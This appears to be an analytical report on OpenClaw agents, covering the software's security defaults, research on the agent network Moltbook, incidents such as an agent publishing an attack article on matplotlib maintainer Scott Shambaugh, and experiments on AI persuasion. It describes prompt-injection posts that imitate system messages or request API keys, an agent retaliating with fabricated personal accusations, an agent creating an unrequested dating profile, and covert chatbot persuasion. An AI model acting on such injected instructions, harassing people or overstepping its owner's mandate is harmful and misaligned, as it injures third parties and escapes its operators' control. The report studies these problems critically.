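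Version 2.0 also lets owners mark passwords and keys as protected, so that OpenClaw inserts them into approved web requests without showing them to the model. This helps if the agent is hijacked, because it can't reveal a key it has never seen. But the feature works only for some requests made from the owner's machine, and not for those made from containers, so owners can't simply combine it with isolation. OpenClaw also stores the protected values unencrypted on the disk.

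**Vetted add-ons.** A company can limit its staff to a short list of skills that someone has reviewed. This removes most of the danger from ClawHub but also much of its appeal, since people use a public site because somebody has already written the skill they need. The company also has to review each update, because it may change what the skill does.

### Criticism of version 2.0 and the developers' replies

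Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in state agencies in March, and complaints about its security were common by the time version 2.0 came out. Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register objected that the release made OpenClaw easier to install but, by default, left its sandbox off and its stored secrets unencrypted.

Pogorelec drew attention to OpenClaw's new shared sessions, in which several people can work with one agent. The developers state that the sharing controls are not a security boundary, so they suit a family or team whose members trust one another. Pogorelec also noted that the "incognito" mode, which doesn't save the usual transcript, still sends every message to the company that runs the model and lets the gateway's operator watch. The browser app stores part of the conversation unencrypted to speed up loading. The documentation discloses all this, but the word "incognito" could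 easily mislead someone who doesn't read it.

The developers' main answer is that OpenClaw's "conservative defaults" already limit who can reach the gateway and message the agent. "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape," they write. This is a fair reply to the criticism about exposed panels but a poor one to the criticism about prompt injection, because by default the agent can run commands based on what it reads without asking first.

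They also reject some reports on principle. OpenClaw assumes that one trusted person, or a group whose members trust one another, controls each gateway. If an injected instruction makes the model misbehave but the agent stays within the permissions its owner gave it, the project doesn't count that as a vulnerability. The distinction is useful to programmers, who can fix flaws in access controls but not in a model's judgement. It makes little difference to the owner, since an agent allowed to send mail and read files can do a great deal of harm within those permissions.

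The developers have been open about many of these limits. Their release notes state that direct execution remains the default and that shared roles don't isolate hostile users from each other. The notes also record a documentation change that qualified earlier claims about OpenClaw's security. In the version 2.0 announcement, the developers asked users to tell them when they get something wrong.

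The remaining disagreement is about the default settings for new users. VentureBeat suggested that NanoClaw, a rival that runs its agents in containers by default, is a better fit for organisations that want tighter limits. OpenClaw could also turn on its own sandbox for new users, but many skills would then fail until the owner gave them network access.

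## What agents did on Moltbook, and how much of it was human

On Moltbook, researchers could watch tens of thousands of agents write to one another in public. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest record so far, with 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 accounts from the launch on 28 January to 31 July 2026. Activity peaked in the second week, after which comments levelled off while posts kept declining. A separate archive used in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) already held 3.1 million posts by 6 May, so about 95 per cent of the 3.25 million posts probably date from the site's first 100 days.

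The two collections differ much more in their number of comments, and the archive has only 1.7 million. Moltbook's interface for outside programs returns only part of a long discussion, so each team's count depends on how it gathered comments. This explains some of the disagreement about how much agents talked to each other.

### Who wrote the viral posts

Moltbook became famous for posts from its first few days, in which agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and calling for the end of humanity. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) concluded from the first nine days that agents spontaneously develop governance, economies and organised religion. Li studied the first fourteen days and concluded that people were behind nearly all of the viral material.

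People could disagree so sharply about how much of Moltbook was human because "human" can mean several things. A person might post directly from an agent's account, dictate a text, ask the agent for a post about machine consciousness and leave the wording to it, or write a file describing the agent's personality and then ignore the agent for weeks. Posts made in these different ways can look exactly alike.

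Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for keywords. Keyword counts show how common a topic was but not who chose it. They are still useful for checking the headlines. Only 646 posts (0.47 per cent) were hostile to humans, compared with 13,644 friendly ones.

Li tried to identify human prompting from the timing of posts. In the first week, Moltbook's instructions told agents to visit every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while human prompting would make the timing irregular.

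For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the gaps between posts, ignoring comments. Li then divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average to get the coefficient of variation, which is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and rises as the timing becomes more erratic. Li labelled accounts below 0.5 autonomous, those above 1.0 human-influenced, and the rest ambiguous. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had enough posts. Of these, 15.3 per cent were labelled autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent ambiguous.

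Li then searched for keywords on six viral topics, found the earliest post on each and looked up its author's timing score. Li also compared each topic's share of posts before Moltbook's outage in early February with its share after the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li classified a topic as probably human if its first author scored above 1.0 or if its share fell by more than half.

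| Topic | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |

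The evidence was mixed on the sixth topic, proposals for private languages between agents. None of the six topics began with an account that Li could classify as autonomous.

### How far the timing method can be trusted

Li's percentages depend on the assumption that autonomous agents post at regular intervals. But an agent that visits on a schedule may have nothing to post on most visits. If it posts on each visit with probability p, independently of the others, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. An agent that posts on a tenth of its visits scores about 0.95, close to the range Li calls human-influenced, even if no one has intervened since installing it.

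An interruption can push even a perfectly regular agent over the threshold. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage, scores about 1.4. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage. Then, on 5 February, Moltbook changed the interval between visits to half an hour, according to the instruction files that Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered for *Form Without Function*. An agent that followed both versions would look erratic for that reason too.

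Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the timing of the 100 busiest accounts still active in early March. They found that 99 acted at irregular intervals, though most acted far too fast for a person. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't test Li's categories directly, but they show that heavily automated accounts can have irregular timing. Conversely, Li acknowledges that a person could schedule dictated posts at even intervals and pass as an autonomous agent.

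Li's main check on the method was the outage. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li inferred that agents prompted by hand came back first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts on 3–6 February to scheduled agents resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, and the reset had disconnected every agent. The six-hour result may also come from the way the score is calculated. Accounts that returned quickly had probably posted before the outage, so their records contained a long gap, which raises the irregularity score.

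The dates are also a problem. Li says the outage began at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, but that would make it 68 hours long rather than 44, and Wiz was still testing the live site that night. A start at the same time on 1 February would fit both the 44-hour length and Wiz's testing. If Li's calculations also used the wrong date, the "before" period is missing a full day of posts.

Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the type of X account behind an agent, were unrelated to timing. Li interprets them as separate kinds of influence. That is possible, but it leaves the timing method without independent support.

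The search for the first post on each topic was also loose. The earliest "consciousness" post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and nothing links it to the later claims of awareness that people shared. A topic's falling share isn't a reliable sign of human prompting either. The share for "my human" fell almost fourfold, but Li traces the phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents post about something they had helped their human with. More than 37,000 accounts posted for the first time late in Li's study. If they wrote about other things, the older topics' shares would have fallen even if nobody had stopped prompting.

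Tracing individual posts gives better evidence. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to accounts that people used for marketing, and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

Zhang and colleagues found that agent activity peaked during the North American and European working day, and inferred that people ran most agents interactively. But OpenClaw often runs on a personal computer, and agents would show the same pattern if their owners switched those computers off at night.

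Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that better tools won't show who wrote a given post. Anything an agent writes by itself, its owner could have privately instructed it to write at the same time, and an outsider would see the same text, time and replies in both cases. They make a partial exception for responses to news events. An agent that responds faster than any person could have typed an instruction probably acted alone, but a slower response doesn't show whether it did.

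Their argument applies to people who can see only the public site. An owner's chat history or the records on the computer where the agent runs could settle many cases, but none of the Moltbook studies had access to either. People were behind at least some of the famous posts, and nobody has traced any of them to an agent acting without prompting. Li's figure of 54.8 per cent is too unreliable to use as an estimate of how much of the site was human.

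### Whether agents answered one another

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. About 60 per cent of posts received no comment. Where comments came, they arrived after a median of 55 seconds. In 85.6 per cent of discussions nobody replied to any comment, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts.

This was partly Moltbook's doing. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents worked through on each visit did not include looking for replies to their own posts. The new version made this the top priority, but the share of discussions in which the post's author took part barely changed over the next four days, from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Four days is too short to tell whether the new version worked.

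Researchers also measure reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that run both ways because each has commented on the other. All the estimates for Moltbook are low:

- about 1 per cent in a twelve-day sample by Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*
- 1.1 per cent in Li's data
- 3.3 per cent in the 40-day collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues
- 4.1 per cent in the nine-day collection by Zhang and colleagues

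The lowest figures come from the studies with the least complete comment data. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, and Li had 11.6 per cent of all comments, so their counts miss some answers. Still, even 4.1 per cent is far below the 30 to 60 per cent that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human communities.

Di Ciocco and colleagues made a more careful comparison, matching Moltbook's first six months with the six months after Reddit first let users create their own communities, in 2008. They sorted every group of three connected accounts by who had commented on whom. Groups in which one account commented on two others and neither answered were more common on Moltbook. Reddit had more chains of conversation and more pairs who replied to each other. The comparison can't separate the effect of agents from that of eighteen years of change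 on the internet, but it rules out Moltbook's newness as the whole explanation for these differences.

Agents hardly ever argued. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to what came before. They found no argumentative connection in 64.6 per cent of cases, support in 34.2 per cent and disagreement in 0.01 per cent. Because of its training, the model may miss agents' polite objections, so the true figure for disagreement could be several times higher, but that would still be tiny. Zhang and colleagues counted 74,138 mentions of conflict, but an agent can mention conflict, for example by writing about war, without disagreeing with anyone.

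Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2 per cent of comments on Moltbook were exact copies of another comment, and one text appeared 10,637 times. According to Li, four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the early data, nearly all on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

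Researchers disagree about how common such groups were. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of accounts, including one family of 141 with numbered names. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99 per cent of the X accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, so this finding is weak evidence of how many people were involved. In the same data, 71.1 per cent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description, as accounts opened just to link to an agent might.

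Agents paid little attention to what communities were for. The travel community in the 40-day data contained no posts about travel, and 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that communities' names matched their contents less well than on early Reddit, and that the match got worse over the six months.

Zhang and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that the agents that talked most about consciousness and identity interacted least. The quarter of agents that used such language most had 22 contacts on average, fewer than the 35 in the next quarter but more than the 18 in the quarter that used it least.

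### Whether agents influenced one another

Agents could have changed one another's behaviour just by reading posts, without holding conversations. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) presents the site as a network in which information travels fast, because two agents are 3.4 contacts apart on average. Such short distances make rapid spread possible, but they aren't evidence that agents acted differently because of what they read.

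In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues tested for spread directly, using 370,737 posts from the first twelve days. They tracked mentions of 47 technical abilities, from ordinary programming tools to software exploits, and borrowed a measure from the study of epidemics, the number of new cases each case produces. They estimated it as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that had mentioned an ability by the end, among those that mentioned any. For abilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as automated trading, f was 71.7 per cent, which gives an estimate of 3.5. For risky abilities, the estimate was about 1.3.

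In an epidemic, a number above 1 means that the disease is spreading, but the researchers point out that their formula gives a number above 1 whenever anybody mentions the ability at all. In a more informative test, they shuffled the mentions' timestamps 1,000 times to see whether the real mentions clustered more than chance would produce. Mentions of harmless and dual-use abilities did, but mentions of risky ones did not. This clustering could also have come from owners who read the same news and gave their agents similar instructions.

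Research on vocabulary supports the same conclusion. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* argues that communities differ in language because they attract different agents, not because agents adjust to their neighbours. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tested whether the 50 most common words in each of 20 communities persisted more than chance would predict, and found no statistically significant result in any of them. With only 50 words per community, the test could have missed a weak effect, but it should have detected a strong local culture.

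Moltbook's operators had much clearer influence over the agents. On 8 February they limited what new accounts could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell by 88 per cent. Six days later they told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, and the number of such posts there fell by 83 per cent. But total activity was falling too, and their share of posts in that community dropped by only about five percentage points. General advice to upvote good contributions had little effect, with 97.3 per cent of comments receiving no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carried out explicit steps and mostly ignored encouragement.

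### Spam, scams and injection attempts

On 31 January, accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) divides these into two campaigns, probably run by one person. The larger one repeated a slogan offering "karma for karma" (karma is Moltbook's reputation points). The other used prompt injection. Its posts opened with a cheerful greeting, then imitated a hidden system message telling readers to upvote and follow the sender. Nobody has established how many agents obeyed.

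10a Labs, an AI-security company, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. The model labelled 18.28 per cent of them harmful in some way. Most of these were manipulative (12.88 per cent of all posts) or toxic (3.7 per cent), though the company warns that the manipulative category probably includes too many posts. The two spam campaigns account for about a sixth of the harmful posts. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48 per cent, were malicious, meaning they attempted fraud, theft or a technical attack. This figure is the most reliable because a security specialist reviewed those posts.

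The company grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes. Some asked agents for their API keys. Some offered free use of an expensive model through an address whose owner could then read everything the agent sent. Others told agents to install skills from unknown sources or run programs on their owners' computers. One post invited agents to register as citizens of an agent government and recommended software that, in the company's judgment, would copy their API keys and add the computer running it to a botnet. Such posts often appeared among ordinary technical discussions, where an agent looking for useful tools would likely find them.

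Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who run an archive of Moltbook posts, found 506 posts containing prompt injection in the first 72 hours. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Md Motaleb Hossen Manik and Ge Wang in which 18.4 per cent of posts contained "action-inducing language". Such language can be harmless, as in a tip on making backups.

| What researchers counted | Material | Result |
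|---|---|---|
| Injection posts (Riegler and Gautam) | 19,802 posts, first 72 hours | 506, or 2.6% |
| Posts that refer to injection (*Behind the Prompt*) | 370,737 posts, to 8 February | 1.5% |
| Malicious posts (10a Labs) | 228,684 posts, to 13 February | 1.5% |
| Malicious posts and comments (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 2.5 million items, to 9 March | 7.2% |
| Posts with action-inducing language (Manik and Wang) | 39,026 posts | 18.4% |

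The figures of 1.5 and 7.2 per cent are both meant to measure malicious content. The higher figure includes comments and covers a longer period. Zerhoudi and colleagues also labelled each item automatically, by its similarity to examples that people had already classified, and this method classed nearly half of all economic discussion as malicious. Some of that was probably ordinary promotion. Posts that refer to injection include warnings against it.

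Zhang and colleagues found that agents warned against or reported the post in 7.5 per cent of replies to attacks, went along with it in 4.9 per cent and discussed it as an interesting philosophical question in 17 per cent. The researchers worry that training models to be thoughtful makes them easier to manipulate. However, a reply that goes along with an attack doesn't show that the agent then carried out the request.

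They also report that attack posts scored six times as high as others, and conclude that Moltbook's ranking rewarded them. This result is doubtful because somebody probably inflated the scores of four attack posts. These posts, with titles such as "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening to Autonomy", scored between about 586,000 and 731,000 each, and together received more than half of all the points given to attack posts. Three came from EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which are among the four accounts that Li believes one person controlled. Another agent had published a way to cast the same vote many times. In the later and much larger collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook appears to have corrected the scores or removed the posts.

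Some posts described attacks on computers elsewhere on the internet. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one set of posts describing attempts to guess server passwords, and another in which the same attack tool failed at least fifteen times because the account never gave it the settings it needed. These posts may record real attempts, but an agent can also invent a convincing transcript.

None of these researchers examined the computers the agents ran on, and 10a Labs states that it did not try to measure whether anyone's system was compromised. The studies therefore show that agents regularly came across malicious instructions, but not how many agents followed them.

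### Leaked credentials and crypto tokens

Apart from the database leak, agents publicly posted information that their owners would have wanted to keep private. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. At least one of the strings was in the format Anthropic uses. Their total of 25,376 "potential security issues" is much less informative, because it includes every mention of an agent's personality file and a single account produced 8,118 of the matches.

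Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a collection about sixteen times as large and found far fewer likely credentials, presumably because they used stricter patterns. The credentials included four GitHub tokens and four keys for the payment service Stripe. The researchers tested keys where they could, and none worked, but some were several days old by then and their owners may have cancelled them. They couldn't check passwords and several other types. The search also found 1,237 different email addresses, and publishing a person's address is a small harm in itself.

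Much of the traffic was about cryptocurrency. In the 40-day data, 64.1 per cent of posts in the main community were automated messages for "minting", or creating, tokens. Zhang and colleagues found one message, for a token called CLAW, posted 2,411 times under 136 account names. They call this financial manipulation. The repetition is good evidence of coordination, but they identify nobody who lost money. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses on the site and confirmed that 3,529 had been used for transactions. In several of the cases they sampled, the transactions took place long before the address appeared on Moltbook.

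## Agents that attacked, impersonated or influenced people

Most agents on Moltbook wrote only to other agents, but OpenClaw agents were also active on sites where people work and meet. In February 2026 one of them published an article attacking a volunteer programmer by name, and another set up a dating profile that its owner had not asked for. Both incidents became well known as stories about machines mistreating people. Two large experiments later in the year provide better evidence of how far AI systems can change what people think.

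### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code through GitHub, and a maintainer then accepts or declines it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) recalls that closing a request from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun was routine. Matplotlib required a human who understood the change to vouch for it. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw.

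The agent had picked a small speed improvement from a list of tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it, so that a beginner could learn from doing it. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", on its blog and linked to it from the declined request. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and it accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice and fear of losing his value to machines. It invented some of the details. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later posted an apology but left the article up.

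### What the operator had instructed

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the agent as a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, check for replies on a schedule and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

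The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. (One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently missing a "not".) After complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the article and never explained why.

They also released the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls its soul. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its few rules was not to be an "asshole". The agent may have written two of the more combative lines itself, since OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it and the operator didn't know when those lines had appeared.

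Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. His main evidence is the account's activity record. He found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article came eight hours into that stretch. The agent also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have done by hand.

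This is strong evidence that software did the writing, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea. The operator could have sent the agent a message during those eight hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. The personality file in the operator's statement matched one posted on the agent's blog, but the operator could upload to the blog, so the match adds little evidence. Only the agent's logs, including the operator's messages, could settle who had the idea, and nobody has published them. The most likely explanation is still that the operator didn't direct the attack, mainly because the operator's account fits the way people commonly ran these agents.

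Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* objected that a Wall Street Journal report could leave readers thinking the agent was sentient and wanted to hurt people. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) argued that AI safety researchers have an incentive to find evidence of machine autonomy. Shambaugh compared the case to blackmail, but public harassment is a better description because the agent published straight away and made no private threat. These objections don't change what happened to him, which didn't depend on the agent having feelings.

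### Who could have stopped it

The operator could have intervened most easily, by asking to approve posts before publication or by switching the agent off. The operator could also have withdrawn the agent's GitHub login, so a later comment from the agent's account was wrong that an operator can do little beyond adding a note to an agent's instructions.

GitHub could also have stopped the agent's public posts by closing its account and blog, both of which GitHub hosted. This would have worked wherever the agent was running, although Shambaugh stressed that no central company can shut down OpenClaw agents themselves, which run on free software on private computers. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted to preserve the record. The companies whose models the agent used were poorly placed to intervene, since the operator switched between several of them and no one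 company saw everything the agent did.

Shambaugh thought the operator was responsible in theory, but he didn't know the operator's name. He found clues to the person's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt, and he has called for rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator. Without a name, there is no one to sue for defamation. Two publishers in Munich did know whom to sue when Google's AI-written search summaries falsely linked them to scams. A regional court treated the summaries as Google's own words and ordered the company to stop spreading the claims, Techdirt reported in July 2026.

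Shambaugh responded mainly by writing his own account within a day. He was unusually well prepared because he already knew how OpenClaw worked and had long limited what he published about himself. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, after which it stopped posting on GitHub.

Shambaugh estimated informally that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its article and not to his reply. The technology news site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool used by its reporter had made up. Unlike the agent's article, this story had a known publisher with a reputation to protect. Ars Technica withdrew it, and the reporter apologised.

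### Dating profiles on MoltMatch

On MoltMatch, which extends the idea of Moltbook to dating, agents browse profiles and flirt for their owners. *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes one version by independent programmers and a later one by the company Nectar AI.

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. The agent made him a dating profile on MoltMatch and began screening potential dates. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

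Luo operated the agent that misrepresented him. His instruction was broad enough to cover a dating site, so he could have prevented the problem by naming the platforms he meant. Nectar AI could have prevented it by having owners approve a profile before it went live. The harm was small and Luo could undo most of it, since he controlled the agent and had not yet matched with anyone.

June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had no such control. AFP found her photographs on the profile of "June Wu", which had nine matches and ranked third among the "most wanted" on Nectar AI's version of the site. Chong had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down.

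Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photographs. He said that agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. That list can't be complete if Luo's agent made its own profile, but a fake X account does suggest that a person was behind the deception. If so, Chong was the victim of an old kind of impersonation, and the agent kept the false profile active without further effort from whoever set it up.

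Whoever made the fake account was responsible, but Chong didn't know who that was. Nectar AI could have removed the profile, and X could have removed the account. Neither company, nor the site itself, answered AFP's questions. Like Shambaugh, Chong was a third party who depended on a platform's willingness to help, but she was less able to press for that help publicly.

### How persuasive AI can be in conversation

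A quarter of some online commenters sided with one agent's article, which is weak evidence about influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

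AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, which ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. Most of the human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
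| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. An agent that invents details, as MJ Rathbun did, may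 therefore lose little or no persuasiveness.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average. A conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years added 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

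*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But all these studies paid people to take part in a conversation. This ensured that participants received the message, a step that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from getting people to accept it.

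### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

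Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If support for a monthly payment of $1,500 had been a ballot question, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 per cent of users never encountered it. The rest saw it only in passing, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users with more openings for the subject received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

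Users of the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they didn't use it less during the study.

The tenfold difference between the two methods partly reflects timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was strongest. If it faded at the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues observed, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 within months, close to the covert result. A single open conversation would then be less influential than it first appears, but this wouldn't make the covert method effective, because its effect would probably fade too.

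### Fleets of covert agents

Neither experiment tested a large group of agents posing as separate people and posting across public discussions, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations.

A fleet of agents would avoid some of the limits that Velez and colleagues found. A chatbot must wait for its user to mention the economy, but an agent on a forum can join a discussion that is already about it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch a biased chatbot by asking it the same questions over time. That works for a company's public product but not for thousands of accounts with unknown operators. The operator also avoids the commercial penalty, because it can replace any account that readers come to distrust.

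To pass as human, an agent would also have to write at something like human length and speed, at least in live conversation, and the AI lost its lead over the best debaters when it did so. A covert fleet would therefore be more like a large supply of well-prepared debaters than a superhuman persuader. It would still be very useful to anyone who couldn't afford to hire debaters.

The agents would also need people to talk to them at length. The median policy conversation in the first three experiments lasted 14 minutes. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, and each worked as well as the open one about basic income, support among all voters would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, and most of that might be gone within months. A shift that small could decide only a very close vote. Many accounts repeating the same opinion can also make it look popular, even to people who never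 reply to any of them. Neither experiment measured this danger, and the calculation leaves it out.

### The burden on volunteer projects

Agents already burden volunteer-run projects, even when they persuade nobody, because volunteers have to read code that an agent can submit in minutes. Shambaugh describes a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents that strained matplotlib's reviewers even before OpenClaw, when people mostly pasted in AI output by hand. The evidence for this burden is mainly maintainers' testimony and the rules they have written, not measurements of the hours they lost.

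Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids bots and agents from interacting with the project directly, whether by submitting code, reporting problems or commenting. People may use AI to understand the code or look for ideas, but they must disclose it when they submit a change and must not take on anything they couldn't solve without it. The maintainers reject low-value contributions they believe are AI-generated, and may ban the people responsible. They also close any AI-generated answer to a beginner's task, because these tasks are meant to bring in new volunteers.

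Other projects set different limits. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, bars agents from submitting code on their own and asks people not to let AI speak for them in discussions: "If the developers want to chat with a chatbot, they can do so themselves." The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, which teaches researchers to program, excludes agents partly on security grounds and gives maintainers a standard reply to send.

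webpack's *AI Usage Policy* is looser. The project, which makes a tool for packaging website code, allows contributors any software they like but holds them fully accountable and expects them to answer questions about their work. Wagtail's *Guidance for AI-led contributions*, for a system that manages website content, was still a draft when published. It accepted contributors' own choice of tools but warned that stricter rules might follow.

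The looser rule is easier to apply fairly, because a reviewer can ask a contributor to explain the code without having to prove how it was written. A ban on agents requires reviewers to recognise them. MJ Rathbun did not hide that it was an AI, but an agent with an ordinary name and profile might have gone unnoticed. Enforcing a ban can also provoke a dispute, as Shambaugh found when he applied matplotlib's earlier rule.

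Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* expects that if agents began writing the magazine's articles or the profession's exams, which are also written by volunteers, the profession would soon identify and discipline the actuaries behind them. A profession can do that because it knows its members, whereas open-source projects accept work from strangers and would lose many useful contributors if they stopped.

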